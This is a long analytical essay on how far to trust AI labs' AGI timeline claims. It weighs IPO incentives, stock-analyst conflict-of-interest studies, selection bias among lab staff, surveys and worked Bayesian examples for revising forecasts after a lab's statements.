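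Like other costly signals, the promise tests only what a lab believes, so it can expose liars but not people who have fooled themselves. A third lab that sincerely puts its chance of success at 80 percent, when the real chance is 10 percent, would sign as readily as the strong one.

AI companies' spending is some evidence of what they expect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, compared with $131 billion on hand. Anthropic would be in serious trouble if demand for its models stopped growing, so it presumably expects demand to grow. But the computing power could pay for itself if customers kept buying more of what they buy now, so the commitments are much weaker evidence that Anthropic expects powerful AI by any particular date.

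### What a lab gains from its dates

Investors will pay more for a company they think is about to build AGI. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), and published its IPO filing in October. At that valuation, a statement that raises the share price by 1 percent is worth almost $10 billion to shareholders.

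OpenAI was preparing to go public throughout the second half of 2026. It filed confidential IPO paperwork in June (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO*, 2026). Later that month, Altman was reportedly holding out for a valuation of a trillion dollars (Dina, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, 2026). The finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). In November, Brockman said that OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). So when Brockman said in September that AGI had arrived, and when Altman said in December that the singularity was near, both men had a financial reason to say so, whether or not they believed it.

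Predicting early dates for AGI helps companies with other audiences too. Researchers want to work where AGI is about to be built, especially if they will own shares in the company. Customers who expect AI to do most office work soon have a reason to start buying now. Politicians pay more attention to something that will happen while they are in office, and Anthropic told the White House to expect powerful AI within that time.

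Predicting an early date for AGI may even make an early arrival more likely. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts bring in funding and talent, which can speed up the work. They compare this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubled at a steady rate. Chip makers adopted it as a shared timetable, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

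Predicting a late date for AGI also has advantages. Legislators have little reason to regulate a technology that is decades away, and the public has little reason to fear it. A company that names a late date, or none, also avoids the embarrassment of missing an early one. Labs therefore have incentives to predict both early and late dates, but a company that needs hundreds of billions of dollars probably has more to gain from an early one.

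For several years, a contract with Microsoft gave OpenAI a direct financial interest in whether AGI had arrived. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end at AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain from announcing it at Microsoft's expense. Willison (2026) traces the clause's wording from 2019 onwards in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. A 2023 agreement reportedly included a $100 billion profit test for AGI, which would have made an early announcement difficult.

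In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, according to OpenAI (2025). A positive verdict would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. This was a rare arrangement for having independent experts assess an AGI claim with a lot of money at stake, but it lasted only six months. In April 2026 the companies agreed that the payments would run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to OpenAI (2026), and Willison concluded that the clause was dead. By the time Brockman said he thought AGI was here, his opinion had no effect on the payments, and no panel had to check it.

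A lab's interests can also affect the evidence that outsiders use to check its claims. Sarma and colleagues recall that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, the set of hard mathematics problems on which o3 did well, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. This doesn't prove that the score was misleading. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are more convincing evidence, since a computer can check a proof no matter who paid for it.

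### Stock analysts with a client to please

Too few AGI forecasts have been settled to measure how much speakers' interests distort them, but stock analysts have made thousands of forecasts under a similar conflict of interest. Investment banks earn fees for selling a company's new shares and also employ analysts who forecast its performance for investors.

Dechow, Hutton and Sloan (2000), in *The Relation Between Analysts' Forecasts of Long-Term Earnings Growth*, examined 7,169 forecasts that analysts made around 1,179 share offerings between 1981 and 1990. The analysts predicted on average that earnings would grow by 16.2 percent a year for five years, but earnings grew by only 5.7 percent a year. At the predicted rate, earnings would have more than doubled over the five years instead of rising by about a third.

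Analysts at the bank leading the sale overestimated growth by 14.4 percentage points a year, while other analysts overestimated it by 10.3 points. The companies the two groups covered grew at about the same rate, so the difference came from the forecasts. Analysts also tended to predict faster growth when their bank received higher fees.

But the error was still more than 70 percent as large among analysts without a client to please. They weren't entirely disinterested, because their banks might have hoped to win the next sale. Still, ignoring every analyst with a direct stake would have removed less than a third of the excess optimism. The boldest forecasts also deserved the largest discount. For analysts at the lead bank, actual growth was only about a sixth of the forecast, so a prediction of 30 percent typically meant about 5 percent.

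Insiders at AI labs, like banks that sell a company's shares, may know more than outsiders but have a conflict of interest. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, tested whether such a bank's advice is worth more despite the conflict, using 391 companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991. In the month when analysts could first comment, those at the lead bank issued 50 percent more "buy" recommendations than those at other banks. Over the two years after the sale, shares recommended by the banks that sold them did more than 50 percentage points worse than shares recommended by other banks.

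Twelve of the 14 major banks in the study did worse when recommending their own clients than when recommending other companies, so lack of skill doesn't explain the result. Investors saw some of the bias, since a share rose by 2.7 percent on the day its own bank recommended it, compared with 4.4 percent when another bank did. But they should have discounted the banks' advice on their own clients much more heavily. In this case at least, the banks' conflict of interest outweighed any inside knowledge they had.

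Stock analysts are more careful when someone will soon check their forecasts. Lin and McNichols found that analysts with a client to please were more optimistic than others about long-term growth, but not about near-term earnings. This suggests that an AI lab insider's forecast about the next model deserves more trust than the same person's forecast about AGI.

An analyst who shades the truth is still hard to distinguish from one who sincerely likes the company, because companies may choose the bank whose analysts already admire them. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, separate the two by comparing analysts' recommendations, which small investors tend to act on, with their earnings forecasts, which large investors follow more closely. A sincere optimist should be positive in both. An analyst who shades the truth has a reason to raise the recommendation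 but keep the forecast low, which pleases the company's managers. They like to report earnings that beat the forecast, so they often steer analysts towards lower numbers shortly before they announce results.

When analysts' banks had sold a company's shares, the more positive their recommendation was, the more pessimistic their earnings forecast. By this measure, more than half of all analysts had shown this two-faced pattern at some point, including many whose banks had no client relationship with the company.

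The same comparison would be useful for AI companies, because a sincere lab should give investors, regulators and recruits about the same date for AGI. Anthropic hasn't been entirely consistent, but its inconsistencies don't all look like salesmanship. Its blog post on powerful AI was bolder than its recommendations to the White House, but its public risk report was more modest about research speed than the confidential version, the opposite of what one would expect from a company trying to impress people.

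### Is it all hype?

If lab heads name early dates only to raise money, people without that motive should expect AGI much later. Many employees have no sales role, and some have publicly asked for something that would hurt sales. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many of them probably own shares that would lose value if governments used those tools. Signing required little of them, since the government would have to do the work, and the request doesn't imply any particular date for AGI. But it would be strange for an engineer to sign the letter if marketing departments had made up the fast progress.

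People who have left a lab no longer have to please their employer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He believed he would lose his shares as a result, which he said made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them, but he couldn't have known that when he refused. He later led the team behind *AI 2027*, the scenario that Greenblatt used for his timetable.

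Kokotajlo's refusal is good evidence that he was sincerely worried about OpenAI. It is only indirect evidence about when AGI will arrive, because he risked the money to stay free to criticise the company, not to back a forecast. According to Sarma and colleagues, he moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, which is still early but later than most lab heads were saying.

Four other prominent people left OpenAI in the same year. The table gives their 2025 views, which Jessica Taylor collected in *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly list in which she also scores old forecasts.

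| Former insider | Work at OpenAI | View in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles Brundage | Policy research | Very roughly, AI clearly superhuman in most respects by the end of 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance research | Strong AGI in 5 to 10 years |
| Andrej Karpathy | Co-founder and researcher | About ten years |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | AI that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years |
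| Bob McGrew | Chief research officer | No date, but no fundamentally new ideas by 2035 |

Most of these dates are later than the lab heads' dates, so loyalty or money may have shortened the official forecasts by a few years. None of the dates is many decades away. The two former heads of research disagree about whether the path is known, even though they worked at the same company. McGrew thinks the main concepts, such as scaling and reasoning, are already known, while Sutskever thinks AI still needs more research.

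Labs occasionally take steps that could hurt their business. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic could lose customers over both measures, so they are better evidence of sincere concern than another essay would be.

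The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, estimated in a December response that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and work at rival labs continue in the meantime. Anthropic could still lose a lot from the delay, but outsiders can't easily measure how much.

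Critics also reply that warnings are a kind of advertising, because a company that says its product might endanger humanity implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. In its October filing, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). The filing's risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when it went public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

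The length is weak evidence of either fear or salesmanship. Shareholders find it harder to sue over a risk that a company disclosed, so lawyers like to include every risk they can think of. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought Anthropic played the danger down by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most problems with controlling AI as ordinary business matters. His reading counts against the idea that Anthropic's leaders thought alarm sold shares, since the filing was their best opportunity to use it.

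A more cynical explanation is that large labs want rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the legislation Amodei proposed in November "regulatory capture", according to Axios. This motive could explain warnings that hurt sales, but it doesn't explain very well why Anthropic would delay its own training while its rivals remained free to continue.

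Hype alone is a poor explanation for these claims, because too many insiders have kept predicting early dates for AGI after their financial reason to do so weakened, or have argued for measures that would cost them money. Their interests may still bias what they sincerely believe, since it is easier to be convinced of something that would make you rich.

### A lab full of sincere optimists

A sincere forecast can still be inaccurate, because people choose where to work partly according to what they expect. Someone who thinks AGI is five years away has a strong reason to join a lab that is trying to build it, while someone who thinks it will take 35 years may prefer a university or another subject.

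Suppose AGI is 20 years away, and 1,000 equally well-informed researchers each make an honest estimate. Their errors cancel out, so their average is exactly right.

| Estimated time to AGI | Researchers | Share who join a lab | Lab employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 10 years | 200 | 25% | 50 |
| 20 years | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| 30 years | 200 | 1% | 2 |
| 35 years | 100 | 1% | 1 |

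The 123 lab employees estimate, on average, that AGI is about 10 years away, which is half the true figure. About 81 percent of them expect it within 10 years, compared with 30 percent of all the researchers. These differences arise even though nobody has lied, misjudged the difficulty of their own project or thought about money.

Asking more employees wouldn't help. If the field and the labs were a hundred times as large, the employees' average would still be 10 years, because a larger sample reduces random error but not selection bias. Their agreement would also seem like stronger evidence than it is. Employees who hear the same date from almost all their colleagues may take this as confirmation, although they all work there because they already agreed.

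The bias may be even stronger among founders. Founding a lab takes more conviction than joining one, so most founders probably belong in the first row of the table.

The example assumes that optimists know no more than anyone else, which may be false. The people who joined OpenAI early because they believed in scaling understood something that others had missed. If the researchers in the first row expect AGI soon because they understand it better, selection fills labs with the best forecasters. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether this is so, because labs would be full of people who expect AGI soon in either case.

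### Bold forecasts travel further

Journalists and social media users then select again from what insiders say. Suppose they quote one in five of the lab employees who expect AGI in 5 years, one in 25 of those who expect it in 10, and none of the others. They will publish 12 forecasts, 10 for 5 years and 2 for 10 years, averaging just under 6 years. Readers would conclude that experts expect AGI in about 6 years, although the average researcher in the example says 20.

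Real collections of forecasts have the same weakness. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, most of them volunteered in books, articles and interviews. Sarma and colleagues quote their conclusion that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years in the future, regardless of when they were made.

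The comparison with failed predictions is weaker evidence against experts than it appears, because only predictions with fairly early dates had had time to fail when the analysis was done. A prediction made in 1990 that AI would take a century, for example, could not yet have failed.

AI Impacts, the research group that also examined the Michie survey, corrected the collection and compared it with surveys of similar people. Survey respondents gave dates up to two decades later than those in the public statements. The comparison was rough, but the gap is what one would expect if people with early dates are more likely to volunteer a forecast, because surveys also reach people who wouldn't. AI Impacts also found that people working specifically on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did, which fits the example of the sincere lab.

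Taylor's scoring of 12 predictions about 2025 shows how this works with recent forecasts. She judged nine too optimistic about AI, one partly right and one correct. The correct one came from Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, who predicted that no system would pass more than four of ten difficult tests. The remaining forecast, Taylor's own, was too pessimistic because she doubted that language models would be able to handle a certain type of word puzzle.

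The nine failures included Amodei's prediction about 90 percent of code and Elon Musk's 2024 prediction that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human the following year. In 2025 Musk said that AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure", which makes his new deadline the end of this month. He also said "next year for sure" in 2019, when he predicted a million robotaxis.

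Taylor's list doesn't show that three quarters of all AI forecasts are too optimistic. She calls it a convenience sample and notes that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to expect a lot from AI. One of the failed forecasts came from Aidan McLaughlin, who was working at OpenAI and gave a 60 percent chance that one of its reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. OpenAI solved one only nine months after his deadline.

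Some modest forecasts by insiders were accurate or too cautious, but few people remember them. Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic predicted in 2025 that models would work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. By METR's measure, one model could complete 12-hour tasks about half the time in February 2026. OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was fairly confident of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. The Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 was a far bigger discovery than OpenAI had forecast for that year.

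### Staff, experts and the public

A poll avoids some of this selection because everyone in a group gets the same question. In August 2026 Anthropic polled its staff and US adults, and published the results in *The AI expectations gap*. Among the employees who responded, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

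That agreement makes it less likely that the gap exists only because the public doesn't know how good AI is. Employees may know more about how fast it is improving, including from unreleased models. But they also chose to work at Anthropic and own shares in it, so we can't tell from the poll whether their answers reflect better information, selection or financial interest. They may well be right. Since they answered, AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which would surely count as a Nobel-level discovery if there were a Nobel Prize in mathematics.

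In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would reach a much more demanding milestone, outperforming 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens before 2100. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, both more than twenty years after Anthropic's official date for powerful AI.

Part of this gap comes from the word "every", since a single occupation that is hard to automate would delay the milestone. The panel isn't a neutral sample either, because its members had to be willing to answer long surveys, and outside forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The staff's early dates and the panel's late ones could both be biased, so the correct date may not be close to either.

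A change in someone's forecast is more informative than the forecast itself, because hiring can't explain why the same person gives a different date a year later. If Anthropic asked the same employees again in August 2027 and their dates had moved, the reason would have to be something they had learned or some new pressure on them. The institute already surveys a fixed panel this way. Over the past year, most of the experts and forecasters who explained a change of mind said AI had progressed faster than they expected.

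## How to revise a forecast after a lab's statement

A forecaster who hears a lab's claim about AGI can use Bayes' rule to decide how far to move. The work has four steps:

1. Before reading the statement, write down the probability that AGI, under a stated definition, will arrive by a stated year.
2. Guess how likely the lab would be to make this statement if AGI does arrive by then, and how likely if it doesn't.
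3. Divide the first guess by the second to get the likelihood ratio, and multiply the odds by it.
4. Shrink the ratio if the statement rests on evidence that already went into step 1.

The probabilities in the examples that follow are illustrative.

### A boast and a commitment

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2030, or odds of 0.25. Then a lab makes a general boast, as OpenAI did when Brockman called Astra a "generational leap" (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model*, 2026). Perhaps a lab would say such a thing 90 percent of the time if AGI were coming by then, and 60 percent if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5, so the odds rise to 0.375 and the probability to 27 percent.

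Now suppose the lab instead commits to a test. It lets outsiders choose ten research projects that would each take a person two weeks, promises that its system will finish eight of them unaided by a certain month, and agrees to refund its largest customers if the system fails. A lab might do this 50 percent of the time if AGI were coming by 2030 and 10 percent of the time if it weren't. That ratio of 5 raises the probability of AGI by 2030 from 20 to 56 percent.

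All four guesses could easily be wrong, and some errors matter more than others.

| Statement | Chance of it if AGI arrives by 2030 | Chance of it if not | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boast | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Boast, if nearly every lab boasts | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 22% |
| Commitment | 50% | 10% | 5 | 56% |
| Commitment, if fewer labs would make it when AGI is coming | 40% | 10% | 4 | 50% |
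| Commitment, if it is harder to fake | 50% | 5% | 10 | 71% |
| Commitment, if it is easier to fake | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 38% |

For the commitment, the result depends most on how often a lab would make it when AGI is not coming by 2030. Nobody can tell from experience whether that figure is 5, 10 or 20 percent, so the result should be given as a range, from about 38 to 71 percent. The starting probability also matters. The same ratio of 5 raises a starting probability of 5 percent to only 21 percent, and one of 50 percent to 83 percent.

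The 10 percent is also an average over very different futures. A lab that will build AGI in 2032 looks much like one that will build it in 2030, so it might well make the same commitment. The next table splits these futures into narrower cases.

| When AGI arrives | Probability before | Chance of the commitment | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 20% | 50% | 56% |
| 2031 to 2033 | 20% | 25% | 28% |
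| Later or never | 60% | 5% | 17% |

(The last column adds up to 101 because of rounding.) The commitment mostly lowers the share of the distant dates, from 60 percent to 17. It does less to distinguish 2030 from 2032, which is the difference a reader of the headline would care about.

### Bad news and silence

When a lab says something that could drive away investors or staff, a forecaster has less reason to suspect salesmanship. Suppose a lab announces that it now expects AGI two years later than before. It might do so 5 percent of the time if AGI were coming by 2030 and 20 percent of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 0.25, which lowers an earlier forecast of a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2030 to about 6 percent.

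The ratio should be closer to 1 when the old date is about to be proved wrong publicly anyway, because the lab then loses little by giving it up. Working out a lab's interest also takes some care. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's eightfold rise in lines of code was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. This admission is easy to believe because it weakened one of the company's most impressive figures.

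Another of Anthropic's statements looks similar but is harder to interpret. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the company attributing the large jump in ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, to human research and not to help from AI. A lab that wants to impress investors would prefer to say that its AI had sped up its own development. But Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, so the company also had a reason to credit humans.

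A lab's silence is also evidence if the lab would probably have spoken had it known a path to AGI. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AI Futures Project asks readers to imagine that nobody at the AI companies expected to automate coding by 2029. That would be a good reason to think it won't happen by then, so the fact that some researchers there do expect it must be at least weak evidence that it will.

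In the example, the lab makes no commitment 50 percent of the time if AGI is coming by 2030 and 90 percent of the time if it isn't. The ratio is 0.56, which lowers the probability from 20 to 12 percent. If a lab that boasts at almost every launch releases a new flagship without a boast, the ratio is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25, and the probability falls from 20 to 6 percent. The missing boast would therefore be stronger evidence than a boast, which raised the probability only from 20 to 27 percent.

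The possible revised forecasts, weighted by their likelihood, must average to the starting probability of 20 percent. The forecaster gives the commitment an 18 percent chance (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10%). The forecast rises to 56 percent if the commitment comes and falls to 12 percent if it doesn't, and 0.18 × 56% + 0.82 × 12% is about 20 percent. Someone who raises a forecast after every bold statement and never lowers it in a quiet month will drift towards certainty whatever the labs do.

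According to Ledge.ai's *OpenAIアルトマンCEO、年末までに「AGIと呼べる」内部システムを持つ見通し* (2026), a Japanese report from August, Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system that one could call AGI by the end of the year. If OpenAI has announced no such system by January, a forecaster should revise the forecast only slightly. The company might not disclose an internal system, and its leaders use "AGI" so loosely that an announcement wouldn't have meant much either.

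### Three chief executives

Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have all said that AGI is probably a few years away at most. If they were independent witnesses, a forecaster could multiply their likelihood ratios. Three boasts would give a combined ratio of 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, and raise a forecast of 20 percent to 46 percent. Three commitments would give 5 × 5 × 5, or 125, and raise the same forecast from 20 percent to 97 percent.

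Witnesses are independent if, once we know whether AGI is coming, hearing one of them gives no further clue to what the others will say. These three are far from independent. Amodei and Hassabis discussed AGI together on stage at Davos in 2026 (World Economic Forum, 2026), and Hassabis told Axios that he was talking to the heads of other labs about safety measures (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026). The labs also see the same public results and compete for the same investors, so if one of them is wrong, the others are probably wrong for the same reason.

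Suppose half the time the three repeat a view shared across the industry, and half the time each forms his own. The chance that all three boast is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9³ = 81 percent if AGI is coming by 2030, and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6³ = 41 percent if it isn't. The combined ratio is 2.0 instead of 3.4. The same calculation for commitments gives 6.2 instead of 125.

| Who speaks | Probability after boasts | Probability after commitments |
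|---|---|---|
| One chief executive | 27% | 56% |
| Three, fully independent | 46% | 97% |
| Three, repeating a common view half the time | 33% | 61% |
| Three, always repeating a common view | 27% | 56% |

When three insiders back their claims with commitments, treating them as independent would turn a fairly open question into near certainty. If their opinions are even moderately shared, most of that effect disappears, because the main risk is then that the shared view is wrong, and a third person who holds it can't reduce that risk.

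A dissenter would be more useful. If two independent chief executives claimed to know a path to AGI and a third did not, despite having every incentive to, the combined likelihood ratio would be 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.56. The forecast would fall to 12 percent even though the majority had made the claim.

The three may also disagree more than their dates suggest, because companies define AGI differently (Axios, *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off*, 2025).

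### Counting the same evidence twice

A forecaster who starts from 20 percent has usually based that number on public trends, such as benchmark scores, METR's time horizons and AI companies' revenue. Lab heads look at the same trends. If a chief executive is confident because of a graph the forecaster has already used, raising the forecast in response to the executive's statement counts the graph twice.

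This objection applies to much of what executives say. Hassabis told Axios in May 2026 that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 and now thought 2029 possible, because "we can see agents really happening now". Agents were already on sale by then, so people outside the labs could see this too.

The remedy is to make both guesses in step 2 with the public evidence already in mind. When public results are excellent, a lab will boast almost regardless of what it knows privately, perhaps 95 percent of the time if AGI is coming by 2030 and 85 percent if it isn't. The ratio then falls from 1.5 to 1.1, and the forecast rises only from 20 to 22 percent. The commitment keeps more of its weight as evidence. If good public results also encourage labs to commit themselves, the guesses might become 55 and 20 percent, which gives a ratio of 2.75 and a forecast of 41 percent.

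After this correction, only the lab's private information remains. A forecaster can look for it by asking whether the statement would have surprised someone who had read all the public results. In May 2026, such a reader would not have been surprised to hear that agents were improving quickly, but would have been surprised to hear that a model nobody had seen could run a month-long research project.

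### Turning a lab's date into a range

When a statement includes a date, a forecaster can use other builders' records to put a range around it. Suppose a lab says it will have AGI in three years. The finished cases in this history had slippage ratios from 0.8 to about 5, and the claim of a known path failed, or held only in part, in roughly half the cases that included one. Famous failures are probably overrepresented in those cases, so the table uses a 40 percent chance that the lab lacks an idea it needs. If it does, the table assumes that the lab completes the known steps late and then has a 10 percent chance of finding the idea in each further year.

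| What happens | Years until AGI | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The lab is on time | 3 | 15% |
| The work takes 1.6 times as long | 4.8 | 25% |
| The work takes 2.5 times as long | 7.5 | 20% |
| A step is missing | 4.8 plus the search | 40% |

On these figures, the chance of AGI is 15 percent within the promised three years, 41 percent within five, 77 percent within ten and 92 percent within twenty. The result is sensitive to the last row, the chance of a missing step. If that chance is 20 percent and the other rows are scaled to match, the five-year figure rises to 54 percent. If it is 60 percent, the five-year figure falls to 28 percent.

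This range is itself a forecast based on the lab's date. Someone who has already raised their own forecast because of the lab's statement can compare it with the range, but raising it again because of the range would count the statement twice.

The weights should change as the lab meets or misses interim goals. Suppose it also promised a better coding system within the first year. The chance of meeting that goal would be 90 percent if the lab is on schedule, 40 percent if the work is taking 1.6 times as long as planned, and 10 percent if it is taking 2.5 times as long. If a step is missing, the chance would also be 40 percent, because the known work still takes 1.6 times as long as planned.

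| What happens | Before | If the lab meets the goal | If it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 15% | 33% | 3% |
| 1.6 times as long | 25% | 24% | 26% |
| 2.5 times as long | 20% | 5% | 31% |
| A step is missing | 40% | 39% | 41% |

Meeting the goal more than doubles the chance that the lab is on time but hardly changes the chance that a step is missing. A coding goal measures how fast a lab does work that everyone already knows how to do, so a lab could meet a dozen such goals without showing that it has all the ideas it needs.

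A goal that required the system to find an important new idea in AI research, and outsiders to confirm it, would be different. If the lab had a 60 percent chance of meeting that goal with no step missing and a 10 percent chance with one missing, success would lower the chance of a missing step from 40 percent to 10 percent, and failure would raise it to 60 percent. OpenAI's automated researcher, due in March 2028, could be a test of this kind if the company defines it strictly enough.

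Kokotajlo and his colleagues adjust their *AI 2027* scenario in a similar way. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that AI has progressed 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. They apply this comparison to the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to code. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, it would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 percent in early 2028.

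Stretching a timetable like this assumes that every remaining step will be late by the same proportion and that no step is missing. Two members of the team used their own judgment to correct for this. Eli Lifland had earlier chosen 2030 for a slightly harder milestone when the group's model gave December 2028, and now thinks 2030 looks closer to right. Brendan Halstead thought the new model's 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60 percent.

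### Which evidence from labs deserves most trust

A lab can announce the same fact in an interview or in a document lawyers have read line by line. The table ranks six kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Why it ranks here | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Off-the-cuff remarks | The speaker can be vague and correct the record later, or not at all | Nobody checks the wording |
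| Essays | The writer has had time to choose the words and add qualifications | No deadline |
| Dated goals | They can fail in public | The lab often defines and grades the goal itself |
| System cards | They describe a model that exists, and many people at the lab can spot an error | The lab chooses what to report |
| Securities filings | Shareholders can sue over false statements | Lawyers prefer broad warnings to forecasts |
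| Outside measurements | The people measuring don't sell the model | They cover only what outsiders can see and test |

The bottom of the ranking is based partly on Greenblatt's view. After Amodei claimed that his prediction about code had come true, Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that people shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff statements, even on simple questions, unless something more official backed them up. But he believes specific and precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, the documents a lab publishes with a new model to describe its tests. More people can catch a false claim in a system card before it is published.

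Greenblatt would also like labs to make more predictions about the next 3 to 12 months, with clear rules for deciding whether they came true. He worried that his criticism would discourage executives from making predictions, so he promised to praise those who make predictions that others can check. Short-term predictions are worth encouraging because forecasters can use the results to revise their long-term forecasts while there is still time.

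System cards are less reliable when they report impressions rather than test results. The card for Mythos Preview suggested that the model made Anthropic's staff about four times as productive, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says the claim is unclear. On one straightforward reading, Anthropic would be as happy to keep its AI as to lose it and have every technical employee work four times as fast. Greenblatt said he would radically shorten his timelines if that were true.

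The evidence behind the figure was much weaker. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much output with the model as without AI. Research may not speed up by the same amount, because people who produce more may still have to wait for the same computers and meetings.

Even a biased survey can be useful for measuring change. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* notes that Anthropic's employees reported a coding speed-up of 1.25 times and, seven months later, 4 times. The gain over working without AI therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, or twelvefold. If the employees always claim twice the real gain, the real gain grew from 0.125 to 1.5, also twelvefold. The bias cancels out as long as it stays the same size, though enthusiasm for a new model could easily make it grow. Kokotajlo and his colleagues allowed for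 Mythos being unusually good, which lengthened the gain's doubling time from about two months to three and a half. Kokotajlo then used five months, partly because researchers he respects thought the growth was slower.

Securities filings rank high in trustworthiness because a false statement in one is expensive, but they seldom include a date for AGI, so they are better evidence about contracts and present risks than about timelines. A forecaster may have to rely on a less trustworthy source because it is the only one that addresses the question.

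Outside measurements come first, but they have limits. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points out that the people METR hires to time its tasks have never seen the code before. An employee who knew it well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time, which would make the AI's achievement look smaller. He also passes on METR's rule of thumb that a model always completes about a third of the tasks at its 50 percent horizon, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. So a company can't make up for the failures just by letting the model try again.

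Some of the best evidence can't be published without giving away secrets. Anthropic wrote that its most direct evidence on what caused Mythos's jump was also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", and it gave outside reviewers extra detail instead. A commenter on *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* complained that evidence strong enough to convince Greenblatt would probably reveal too much about how Anthropic works. Greenblatt replied that he also talks to Anthropic's employees and uses the model himself. Most forecasters can use the model but can't talk to the employees, so they depend on reviewers who have access and own no shares in the lab.

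### Whether to listen to executives at all

Some researchers would give executives' forecasts almost no weight. In a December 2024 essay, *Is AI progress slowing down?*, the computer scientists Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor urged journalists and policymakers to stop deferring to insiders. Industry leaders had said for years that bigger models would keep getting better, but many had just switched, within weeks, to saying that the future lay in giving models more time to think.

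Narayanan and colleagues accept that insiders see unreleased models, but they put the advantage at a few months at most, because several companies are close to the frontier and some publish their methods. Such a short advantage is little help with a forecast for three years ahead. The researchers also argue that universities have just as much technical expertise, and that AI forecasting is mostly crude extrapolation of trends, which doesn't take much expertise. When whistleblowers came forward from the labs, their worries about the models rested largely on the same speculation as everyone else's.

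Their final argument is about money. OpenAI needed huge sums for computing power, so Sutskever had a reason to promote scaling while he worked there. When he later ran a company with far less money, he had a reason to say that scaling was running out. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that either opinion was insincere, since he could have started the company because he had changed his mind. According to Understanding AI, Karpathy, who no longer has a lab to promote, also blames fundraising for AI leaders' unrealistic promises.

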